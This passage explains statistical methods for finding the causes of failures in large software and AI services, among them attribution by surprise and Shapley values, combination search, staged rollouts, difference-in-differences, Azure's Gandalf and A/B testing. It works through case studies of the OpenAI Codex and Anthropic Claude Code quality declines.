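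On 128 real anomalies, one of the tool's top three answers matched the conclusion of human troubleshooters 118 times. In four of the other cases, closer study confirmed the tool's answer instead of theirs, bringing its accuracy to 95%. A simpler version that didn't use surprise was 20% accurate. The tool took 3 to 5 minutes per anomaly, while the troubleshooters averaged 73 minutes. But its output only showed people where to look for the cause. In one case it traced a drop in ads per search to queries such as "papal election", and a person had to work out that the public was searching for something advertisers don't pay for. A news event could similarly shift an AI company's metrics by changing what people ask its model.

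Explanatory power is simple to calculate for totals, but a failure rate is a ratio, which can rise even when no part of the service has got worse. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service with two data centres. The success rate rises from 80% to 90% at one and from 50% to 55% at the other, but the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because requests to the weaker centre have grown from 20 to 100 while the other still gets 50.

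*Adtributor* has a formula for ratios, but Zhou and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It introduces the changes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each adds. Their version treats each count in each data centre as a separate change. A simpler version with only two changes, the traffic mix and the success rates, shows how it works:

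| | Old success rates | New success rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Old traffic mix** | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| **New traffic mix** | 60.0% | 66.7% |

The new mix lowers the rate by 11.4 points if it is applied first and by 13.3 if it is applied second, an average of 12.4. The better success rates raise it by an average of 7.6 points, so the two changes together give the observed fall of 4.8 points. Zhou and colleagues report that their method improved the accuracy of five existing root-cause systems on a set of real anomalies.

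The Shapley value is a convention for dividing blame, though. When two changes cause a failure only in combination, it assigns half the blame to each, but that split doesn't measure how much either change matters.

### Searching for combinations

Bhagwan and colleagues searched one attribute at a time because they had found, in a year of advertising alerts, that causes involving several attributes were very rare. Hardware failures at Facebook, however, could depend on a combination of attributes. *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment* (Lin, Curelea and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of servers that failed to come back after a reboot. Experts spent hours tracing the problem to one firmware version on one component model in one server model.

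The researchers' tool searches for such combinations automatically. It uses two scores for a combination of attribute values $X$ and a failure $Y$:

$$\text{support} = P(X \mid Y) \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)}$$

Support is the share of failures that have the combination. Lift is how many times more often the combination and the failure occur together than they would if unrelated. For the cohort with 5% of traffic and 6 of 8 failures, support is 75% and lift is 15. The rate ratio was higher, at 57, because it compares the cohort's failure rate with everyone else's, while lift compares it with the overall average, which includes the cohort.

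Lin and colleagues preferred lift to the plain failure rate because serious causes can have low failure rates. If all of 100 failures share an attribute that also appears in 1% of a million successful requests, only about 1% of the requests with that attribute fail, but the lift is about 99.

The server data had about 20 attributes with some 1,500 distinct values between them, which would allow over 560 million combinations of three. Most never occur, and the tool can skip many others because if a combination is rare among the failures, any longer one that contains it must be at least as rare. The tool also removes near-duplicates. It drops a longer combination if a shorter one has similar or higher lift, and drops a shorter one if a longer one covers almost the same failures with much higher lift. Because it applies the lift test only after listing the common combinations, it can find a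 pair of attributes that is harmful together even when neither looks suspicious alone.

When the researchers ran the tool on historical data from the reboot problem, it found the three attributes in 2 seconds. It also gave the same support and lift to another combination of storage interface, component model and CPU model. The scores could not show which combination was responsible, so an engineer who knew the equipment had to judge.

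The results also depend on the thresholds. Six combinations had a lift above 7 when the minimum support was 40%, compared with about 1,200 when it was 10%. A high minimum support keeps the list short enough to read in an emergency, but the search will miss a fault that causes only a small share of the failures. Scale is also a problem. *KPIRoot+* (2025), a study of monitoring in cloud systems, describes an earlier combination search called iDice as unsuitable for large sets of reports with many attributes.

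### Applying the same ideas to language models

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts statistical debugging to systems in which several language models divide up a task, search the web and run tools. Its method, FAMAS, reruns a failed task several times and looks for actions that recur in the failing runs. In one example, the failing runs repeated a badly worded web search, while the successful runs searched differently.

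The same action may be worded differently in different runs, so FAMAS uses another language model to group equivalent actions before counting them. It identified the responsible action in 29.35% of 184 recorded failures. That would save an engineer some reading, but the engineer would still have to check the answer. Because FAMAS compares repeated runs of one task, it can't find a cause present in every run, such as a bad system prompt.

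Other researchers have had agents built on language models do the investigating. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by such agents to diagnose failures in networks of small services. Agents that correctly identified the service where the fault began often couldn't reconstruct how it had spread to the others. An engineer needs to know both to judge whether a repair will work.

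### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

In autumn 2025, more and more users complained that Codex had become worse around the 15 September launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use of the tool or its main product figures, but assigned engineers to investigate full-time. It published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), signed by Tibo and the Codex team.

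The engineers first simplified the system. They moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used, which removed the kind of mismatch that helped hide Anthropic's memory bug the following spring. They also removed over 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty on-off flags allow about a billion billion combinations, far too many to test or to observe in traffic. When engineers remove many flags at once, they can't tell which one was responsible if the system improves, but that is probably acceptable for a company that mainly wants the product to work.

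OpenAI then trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention from attributes of the requests, including the model, client build, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. Separately, it ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the retention models gave this finding some support. OpenAI withdrew that hardware.

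The other findings came from user reports, code review and direct tests:

- When a conversation nearly fills the model's available context, Codex replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. Compaction had become more common, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each further compaction in a session. OpenAI changed how Codex handles repeated summaries and added a warning to users.
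- A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format, sometimes made the model switch languages in mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- The model sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could lose work if something interrupted it in between.
- It also sometimes retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits, although overall response times had improved.

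Several possible causes turned out to be harmless. The engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and found that the interface had started adding two extra line breaks to requests, which did not affect performance. Evaluations of web search, client versions from 0.40 onward, and two months of prompt changes also found no decline.

OpenAI found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It attributed the complaints to several small faults and to changes in how people used Codex, such as more sessions with compaction and setups with more external tools. The evidence for this is uneven. Tibo's report gives no effect sizes for the hardware or for compaction, so readers can't check whether the small faults add up to what users described. The evaluations could also have missed something that happens only in real use, and an outside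 developer later found another bug, involving environment variables.

### What retention can stand for

OpenAI had no label of success or failure for ordinary Codex sessions, so its engineers used retention as a substitute. Tibo's report does not define the measure, but hourly retention presumably records whether someone who was using Codex in one hour was still using it later. Retention covers every user, including the great majority who never complain, so the company can compare it across every build, cluster and chip.

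Retention is a poor measure of whether an answer was good. People may stop using a coding tool because they have finished their work or gone to lunch. Someone whose code the model has just broken may stay another hour to repair it, and that hour counts as retention. An employee whose company has chosen Codex may keep using it however badly it performs. A fault could also raise retention if users enjoy it, as some might enjoy flattery. Worse answers can therefore raise or lower retention, and the effect may differ between the groups being compared. Users on an expensive plan may also stay longer than others on every type of hardware.

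Retention is also insensitive to rare faults. Even if users had left after every session with the constrained-sampling bug, the share of sessions whose users stayed would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points. Ordinary variation between days of the week could easily be larger.

A difference in retention is a reason to run a test. OpenAI's evaluations of each type of hardware were such a test because they measured performance directly, regardless of which users each type served.

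### False alarms

An investigator who tests one harmless attribute at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing 200 harmless attributes produces 10 false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 30,000. Those 200 attributes also form 19,900 pairs, and if the investigator tests them all, about 995 would cross the threshold by chance.

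One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% for 200 attributes and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But detecting a real cause then takes stronger evidence too, and for a rare failure the investigator may not have enough cases.

Testing the search results on a fresh sample is often better. The investigator searches one set of data freely, writes down the few attributes that stand out, and tests only those on data not used in the search. If the search produced 10 false alarms and one real cause, an average of 0.5 false alarms would pass a second test at the 5% significance level. The real cause should pass again if the new sample contains enough failures. The two samples should contain different users as well as different requests. Otherwise, one person with an unusual setup and hundreds of failed requests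 could create the same false pattern in both.

### Attributes that travel together

Facebook's two combinations would probably have scored equally in a fresh sample too, because the same machines had both.

Events that happen close together in time are also hard to tell apart as causes. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes a tool that searches the log for whoever changed a system within an hour of a failure. The true cause was always among the tool's first three suggestions. In the few cases where it wasn't first, several people or programs had changed the same resources just before the failure.

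Removing duplicates from the results can make this worse, because the method may keep a harmless attribute and discard the harmful one. Liblit and colleagues therefore listed, for each condition they kept, the other conditions whose scores fell most when they removed its runs. The first condition selected for Rhythmbox led them to one bug. The second did not directly help, but they isolated the other bug from the conditions on its list. Liblit's lecture *Statistical Debugging* later reported from experience that the selected predictor is often, but not always, the cause, and that apparently redundant predictors contain clues.

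Knowledge of the system can rule out some suspects. *RADICE* (2025), a method that draws a graph of likely causes, rejected a false suspect that another method had accepted, because the correlation ran opposite to what its designers expected from their knowledge of the system. When nobody has that knowledge, the investigator has to separate the attributes by experiment. For Facebook's servers, the investigator could install the suspect firmware on a few machines with a different storage interface and reboot them.

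### Causes that were never logged

A search can only find attributes that someone recorded. The two Rhythmbox bugs each took several hours to isolate even with the method's help, because they involved relationships in memory that the program's reports did not record. In all five cases where *Adtributor* was wrong, the troubleshooters had information about the business or outside events that it did not have.

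A cause that isn't logged may still be correlated with something that is. Suppose that a fault depends on a security program that large companies install on their staff's computers. The log doesn't record the program, but it does record the subscription plan, so the business plan appears to be the cause. The correlation would also show up in a fresh sample, so checking one wouldn't reveal the mistake. An engineer could reveal it by moving a business account to a clean computer, where the failure would disappear.

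If no attribute stands out, that is only weak evidence against a common cause. The investigator can examine a few failed sessions in detail for things the log leaves out, such as the length of the conversation, the tools installed, or how long the user was away. The company can start logging these as new attributes, and the investigator can repeat the search on sessions recorded from then on.

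## Staged rollouts and the timing of failures

Failures often begin while a company is releasing a change, so people suspect that change before they search the logs. If the company is releasing it in stages, an investigator can compare users who have the change with the same users a week earlier and with users who don't have it yet. The comparison over time also reflects anything else that happened that week, such as a holiday or a surge in traffic, and the comparison between groups also reflects any differences they already had.

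*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method developed at Uber. In its example, a feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. On each of the first four days, the analysis compares the users who have the feature with a control group of the same size and excludes everyone else. On the last day there is no control group, because everyone has the feature.

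The groups are equal in size to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of the data reverses in the combined data. Suppose a change lowers the failure rate by a tenth on both days of a rollout, but the rate without the change triples at the weekend, from 0.2% on Friday to 0.6% on Saturday. On Friday 1% of users have the change, on Saturday 50% do, and the rest serve as controls. Over the two days combined, users with the change fail 0.53% of the time and the others 0.33%. The helpful change looks harmful because nearly all the data on it come from Saturday, when failures are more common.

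Engineers also check a rollout's figures repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence so that repeated checks don't raise the overall risk. They tried it on two groups that differed only by chance, with 168 hourly checks over a week. It gave too many false alarms until they accounted for the similarity between one person's repeated visits.

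### How a fault grows with the share exposed

Let $r_0$ be the failure rate without the change, $r_1$ the rate with it, and $s$ the share of requests exposed to it. The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of the traffic:

$$s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0 = r_0 + s(r_1 - r_0)$$

If the change raises the failure rate from 0.2% to 1.2%, the overall rate rises as follows:

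| Share exposed | Overall failure rate | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21% | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 0.30% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 0.70% | 3.5 times |
| 100% | 1.20% | 6 times |

At the 1% stage, exposed requests already fail six times as often as before, but the overall failure rate has barely changed. A service with a million requests a day would have 2,100 daily failures instead of 2,000, and chance typically shifts that count by about 45. The 10,000 exposed requests would have 120 failures instead of 20, and chance typically shifts that count by only 4 or 5.

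The overall failure rate should rise linearly with exposure, so someone who knows only that rate and the rollout schedule can estimate the effect. Between the 10% and 50% stages, exposure grows by 40 percentage points and the failure rate by 0.4 points, which implies that full exposure adds 1 point.

The formula can also help rule out a change as the main cause. A change that has reached 1% of requests cannot raise the overall failure rate by more than about one percentage point, even if every exposed request fails. If the rate rose by three points during that stage, either most of the rise came from something else or the change is also harming requests outside the exposed group, perhaps by overloading a server that both groups share.

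The line is straight only if $r_0$ and $r_1$ stay constant. They may change, because a company that starts with its own staff or one region will reach different kinds of users later. Some faults appear only under heavy load, and others take hours or days to develop. In those cases the line may curve upward, or the overall rate may keep rising after the rollout has finished.

### Difference-in-differences

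Suppose that some users get a change this week and the rest have to wait:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed users | 0.2% | 1.4% | +1.2 points |
| Users not yet exposed | 0.2% | 0.5% | +0.3 points |

Failures rose by 0.3 points among users who did not have the change, so something else caused that increase. If that other cause had the same effect on the exposed users, the change accounts for the remaining 0.9 points of their increase. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the increase in the unexposed cohort from the increase in the exposed cohort over the same period.

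Because both groups started at 0.2%, comparing them only afterwards also gives 0.9 points. Difference-in-differences is more useful when the groups start at different levels. If the unexposed users had gone from 0.4% to 0.7%, comparing the groups afterwards would give 0.7 points, while difference-in-differences would still give 0.9. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies the method to open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Because adoption was voluntary, the researchers also matched adopters with other projects that had looked similar beforehand.

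The estimate assumes parallel trends, which *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines to mean that every group's average outcome would have changed by the same amount in each period if nobody had received the treatment. An investigator can look for signs of a violation in data from before the rollout, when the gap between the groups' failure rates should be constant. If the exposed users' failure rate was already rising faster than the others', the assumption is implausible.

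A constant gap between two groups' failure rates before a rollout doesn't prove that the gap would have stayed constant without it, as *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) points out. Suppose a company gives a change to subscribers first, and exam season then brings thousands of students with hard questions to the free version. The free version's failure rate rises for a reason that doesn't apply to subscribers, so the estimate of the change's effect on failures is too low, even if the two groups' rates had moved in parallel for years.

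If the gap was already widening steadily, the investigator can make the weaker assumption that it would have kept widening at the same pace. For example, if the exposed users' failure rate had been rising by 0.1 points a week more than other users', the estimate after one week falls from 0.9 points to 0.8.

The comparison also depends on whether changes are measured as differences or ratios. The unexposed rate in the table rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, an increase of 0.3 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. For another group that started at 0.2%, the expected rate is 0.5% by either measure. For a group that started at 0.4%, it is 0.7% if we add 0.3 points and 1.0% if we multiply by 2.5. Comparing groups that started at about the same rate is therefore safer.

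*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a further difficulty with rollouts of AI models. When a company releases a new model because the data its models handle are changing, it compares the old and new models while the data are still changing, and the same shift may already have corrupted the new model. According to the paper, researchers have done little formal work on this problem.

### Comparing late adopters with early ones

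Once a rollout is under way, it may seem natural to use the people who got the change early as a control group for those who get it later. This can give badly wrong answers if the effect grows over time. Suppose that a faulty memory feature stores more bad entries each week. The early group gets the feature in week 2 and the late group in week 3:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
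| Late group | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Between weeks 2 and 3, the late group's rate rises by 0.5 points and the early group's by 1.0. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −0.5 points, as if the feature had prevented failures. In fact it harmed both groups, and the calculation subtracted the growing harm in the early group from the new harm in the late one:

$$0.5 - (1.5 - 0.5) = -0.5$$

*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the method, calls these "forbidden comparisons". An analyst can make them unknowingly, because a standard regression on staggered data averages all comparisons between pairs of groups, including the forbidden ones. Baker (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences Methodology*, explains that the problem arises when the effect varies over time. The remedy is to compare exposed users only with users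 who have not received the change. No such users remain after the last stage of a rollout unless the company keeps some on the old version.

Staggering also helps distinguish the feature's effect from that of an outside event. In the table, the two groups get the feature in different weeks, and each group's failure rate rises by 0.5 points in the week it gets the feature. An outside event would normally affect both groups in the same week. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that some versions of the parallel-trends assumption are partly testable when groups start treatment at different times, but not when they all start at once.

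### How Gandalf links failures to rollouts

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs so many rollouts that a failure usually follows several of them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and that about 45% of its clusters of machines received more than one in a day. Their system, also called Gandalf, tries to work out which rollout, if any, caused a fault, and then whether to stop that rollout.

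Gandalf first groups similar error messages into types of fault. It forecasts how often each type should occur from the past 30 days and flags counts more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then lines up the faults from all machines by how long before or after an update they occurred. A fault counts as a vote against each update that the same machine received before it, and as a veto for each update that the machine received after it, since an update can't cause an earlier fault. The score for timing is

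$$\sum_i w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of vetoes, which come from faults in the 72 hours before the update, and $P_i$ is the number of votes, which come from faults within a window after it. The windows are 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the update, with weights $w_i$ of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so early faults count most. If 50 faults follow an update within an hour and 4 preceded it, the fraction for that window is 47/5, or 9.4. If 50 had also preceded it, the window would add nothing. This protects harmless updates from blame for background faults. In one case, a firmware defect caused faults on more than 200 clusters both before and after an operating system update.

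The score for place is the share of affected machines that received the update during its rollout. Gandalf excludes any update that scores below 80%. Among the rest, it attributes the fault to the update with the highest timing score, which it reduces for older rollouts. The score for place distinguishes between updates best early in a rollout, because once an update has reached 95% of machines, even an unrelated fault will usually occur on machines that have it.

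A statistical classifier then decides whether the damage is large enough to stop the rollout, using measures such as the number of machines and customers affected. A fast version of the analysis examines the hour on each side of an update and takes about 5 minutes, while a slower version covers 30 days and takes about 3 hours. The slower version matters for delayed faults, such as one in a network program that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after they received it.

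Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time (its precision). Li and colleagues report that it caught 100% of real problems (its recall), by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a serious outage.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real problems. The reported recall is 99.8%, but by the usual definition it would be 94.9%, because Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems. The higher figure may be the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing. Precision was 8.7% lower without the vetoes and 58.8% lower without the reduction for older rollouts. Spatial evidence raised precision by 77%.

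One false alarm shows how timing can point to the wrong update. A faulty update deleted an important folder but did no immediate harm. Later, a customer's update to a different program failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified the later update as the cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the component Gandalf identifies may be the trigger of a fault and not the root cause.

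Engineers can also be wrong to dismiss such an alarm. When Gandalf linked failures in one Azure service to an update of another, the team responsible for the update dismissed the alarm because of past experience. The same failures appeared at the next stage of the rollout, and the team then investigated and found a bug in its update.

Gandalf works with crashes, error codes and failed requests, none of which a shallow answer from a language model produces.

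### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 had separate schedules. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those using the default |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left idle for over an hour |
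| Instruction to keep text short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with Claude Code's system prompt |

When the company lowered the default to medium effort, its tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting but much shorter waits on most tasks. It reversed the change after users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple work.

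Claude Code caches recent input so that the model doesn't have to process it again. The cache expires after a period without activity. Since the model would then have to reprocess the session anyway, Anthropic chose that point to remove old reasoning. The caching bug kept repeating the deletion, so if the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

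Each deletion also changed the stored input, so the cache no longer matched and the model had to process more text without it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. If so, forgetfulness and fast-draining limits should have appeared in the same sessions, and an investigator could have used that pattern as evidence.

The 16 April instruction also limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The evidence that the instruction caused problems, the 3% drop in one evaluation, is weaker than the evidence that the caching bug did, because Anthropic could trace the bug's mechanism in the code.

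#### Why it looked like one decline

When several changes overlap, each adds its own term to the overall failure rate, as long as their effects simply add up. If change $j$ reaches a share $s_j$ of sessions and raises their failure rate by $d_j$, the total is

$$r_0 + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + s_3 d_3$$

Anthropic has not published these quantities, but invented ones show the problem. Suppose that 5% of sessions normally go badly. The lower default adds 1 point in 60% of sessions, the caching bug adds 8 points in 10% of them, and the instruction adds 1 point in all of them. On the published dates, the overall rates would be:

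| Period | Active changes | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 5.6% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, caching bug | 6.4% |
| 7–9 April | Caching bug | 5.8% |
| 10–15 April | None | 5.0% |
| 16–19 April | Instruction | 6.0% |

The total varies within a range of 1.4 points, even though sessions with the caching bug go badly more than twice as often as normal. Complaints would be noisier, since people don't report a problem on the day it starts and they describe it in different words. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

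Changes that may have been harmless also drew suspicion because of their timing. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 13 March Opus 4.6 got a much larger context window by default for Max, Team and Enterprise customers. One user quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* suspected the larger window. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that an outside analysis of session logs instead tied the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning, and that Anthropic said this change affected only the display.

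The release notes also suggest that the effort change was more complicated than the dates in Anthropic's account imply. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the 4 March note, which announces medium effort on Opus 4.6 for Max and Team subscribers. Notes from Anthropic (2026) for 6–10 April list a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, users with API keys and users of other companies' cloud platforms. The return for Pro and Max subscribers on the two older models appears only in Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). For Max subscribers, the lower default seems to have lasted about seven weeks instead of five, and the quiet period of 10–15 April may not have existed.

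The delay makes it possible to compare Team and Max subscribers. Both groups got the lower default effort on the same day, but Team subscribers got the higher default back about two weeks before Max subscribers did. If lower effort caused the complaints about intelligence, those complaints should have fallen first among Team subscribers. The two groups probably use Claude Code differently, but Anthropic could check whether their complaint rates had moved in parallel before April.

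#### Two experiments that hid the caching bug

The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One of them, the server experiment that ran only inside Anthropic, changed how messages were queued.

The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning. It happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested the public version often saw nothing wrong either. To see the bug, staff would have needed to use the customers' version in a session that had been idle for over an hour and did not have the display change. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

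A group without failures is a poor control if something else is protecting it. An investigator who compared customers with staff might have concluded that customers' computers or requests were causing the failures. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

### Rollback as a second test

A rollback repeats the experiment in the opposite direction. If the change caused the failures, they should decline when the company removes the change, and only among users who had it. At the 50% stage of the earlier example, a rollback should bring the overall rate from 0.70% back to 0.20%. An outside event might easily begin during a rollout, but it would be a greater coincidence if it also ended at the rollback. A company can learn more by rolling back in stages, because it can then use difference-in-differences again.

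Companies tend to roll back when failures are at their worst, and an unusually bad day is likely to be followed by a better one anyway. Suppose 20 regions average 100 failures a day each and nothing is wrong. By luck alone, the worst region will have about 119 on a given day. If the company rolls back a change there, the count will probably return to around 100, and the rollback will seem to have prevented 16% of failures. *When Do Outcome Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) identifies this effect, regression to the mean, as one of two reasons why parallel trends failed in simulations where treatment depended on earlier outcomes. A better control group would be regions that had an equally bad day and kept the change.

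A rollback or fix is also a weak test when it changes several things at once. Claude Code version 2.1.101, which fixed the caching bug, contained dozens of other changes, including a fix for a separate fault that lost conversation context when users resumed large sessions. If users noticed less forgetfulness after 10 April, either fix could explain it. Turning off one feature flag is a more precise test than returning to an old release, if the flag works. Claude Code had a fault, fixed on 6 March, that let out-of-date flag values persist between sessions, so some users could have kept a change after the company switched it off.

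Effects can outlast their cause in other ways. The caching bug continued until the user closed the affected session, and some people rarely close their sessions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. A user like him could keep seeing the fault for days after installing the fix. On Azure, reversing the update would not necessarily have restored the folder it deleted.

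If failures continue after a rollback, either the change did not cause them or its effects have persisted. Sessions that begin after the rollback, on machines and accounts that never had the change, can help distinguish these possibilities. If they fail as often as the exposed sessions did, the cause is probably something else. If only the older sessions still fail, the change remains a possible cause.

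## A/B tests and feature flags

In a staged rollout, the people who get a change first may differ from those who get it later, and difference-in-differences corrects only for differences that would have stayed constant without the change. A company can avoid this problem by assigning the change at random, which is easy with a feature flag that turns it on for a random percentage of users. A flag that targets particular customers or countries doesn't give a randomized comparison, even if it runs on the same software.

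### Assignment by hashing

Companies usually assign users to versions with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. This keeps a person on the same version from one visit to the next, whereas a coin toss at every visit might switch them. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes how PlanOut, a system used at Facebook, picks a button colour for user 42. It hashes the text `user_signup.my_exp.button_color.42`, which includes the names of the experiment and the setting. Another experiment hashes a different text, so a user's group in one should not predict their group in the other.

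The shopping app Wish uses a similar method. Its software hashes the experiment's name and the user's ID together and reduces the result to a number from 0000 to 9999. The first two digits decide whether the user takes part, and the last two decide which version they get. Someone with the number 0734 is in a test open to 10% of users, and the 34 puts them in the control group if the split is even. If the company expands the test to 20%, that person stays in the control group.

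The hash function used to assign users to groups can create correlations between experiments. Wish's engineers found faults in their original assignment method by running an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022) report in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* that users in the control group of one experiment were more likely to be in the control group of another. With such a correlation, a harmful change in one test can make a harmless change in another appear harmful. The new method still produced the correlation with the old hash function, FNV, but not with two others.

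A sound hash assigns users to groups regardless of how hard their questions are, what plan they pay for or which phone they own. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should match on all of these, and on confounders that nobody has recorded or thought of. Both groups also experience the same holidays and traffic surges.

Companies can also assign units other than users, such as machines, to the experiment and control groups. Google Cloud describes tests of system software that typically use 1% of Google's machines for the two groups. In such tests, one person's requests may go to both groups, so engineers can compare the requests but not the longer-term effects on people.

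### Comparing groups as assigned

Suppose a company offers a memory feature to a random half of its users. A fifth of all users are programmers, who have failures in 5% of sessions, while everyone else has them in 1%. Only the programmers turn the feature on, and it causes no failures. Sessions with the feature still fail 5% of the time, compared with 1.8% in the control group, entirely because of who chose to use it. Analysts should therefore compare everyone who was offered the feature with everyone who wasn't. In this example, both groups have failures in 1.8% of sessions.

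The drawback of measuring the whole group is that it dilutes the effect. If the feature did add one percentage point to the programmers' failure rate, the group's rate would rise by only 0.2 points. An analyst can recover some of the lost precision by keeping only people who reached the point where the two versions differ, as long as the same rule applies to both groups and the change can't affect who meets it. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives the example of a new coupon field on a checkout page. Nobody in the control group can see the field, so the analyst should select people who visited the page. For the Claude Code caching bug, an analyst could have selected sessions when they had first been idle for an hour, because the bug had no effect before then.

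Some measures of chatbot use depart from this principle. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot whose developers A/B test every model update, defines "engagement depth" as the average engagement over a week among people who engaged at all. Imagine a control group in which 50 people send 2 messages each and 50 send 20, an average of 11. If a worse model drives away half of the light users in an otherwise identical test group, the average among those who remain is 14, so depth rises by 27%. A second measure, which covers everyone in the group, would show the loss.

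### Missing users

Random assignment also fails to protect a comparison if people disappear from the data afterwards. This can cause a sample ratio mismatch, in which the user counts in each group don't fit the split the experimenter set. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues, 2019) describes such a mismatch as one of the most useful signs of bad data.

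A chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, shows whether chance could explain the mismatch. If the intended split is even, chance could easily produce a split of 6 to 4 among ten people. For 600 to 400, Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a probability of about 2.5 in 10 billion that chance would produce a split at least that uneven. Microsoft withholds an experiment's results if this probability is below 0.0005. A split of 502,000 to 498,000 would fall below that threshold.

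In about 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests, the number of users in each group didn't match the planned split. In one test, the news site MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Some people used the larger display so much that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed them from the data, which made engagement appear to fall. After the team corrected this, the results showed that engagement had risen.

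A mismatch can also conceal a failure. Suppose 100,000 people get a new client program, and for 2,000 of them it crashes before it can send any report. The remaining 98,000 may show no more failures than the control group. The only sign of trouble is then that 2,000 people are missing from the data, far more than chance would explain.

Microsoft's engineers then look for the cohort where the loss is concentrated, such as users of one browser. They also repeat the analysis without any rule that selected users after assignment. If the mismatch disappears, that rule or its logging is the likely cause.

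### How many users a rare failure requires

Statisticians commonly plan a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If the failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% threshold and the 80% power.

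| Failures per 10,000 users | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 100 to 200 | 2,300 |
| Rise from 10 to 20 | 23,500 |
| Rise from 1 to 2 | 235,000 |
| Rise from 1 to 1.5 | 780,000 |

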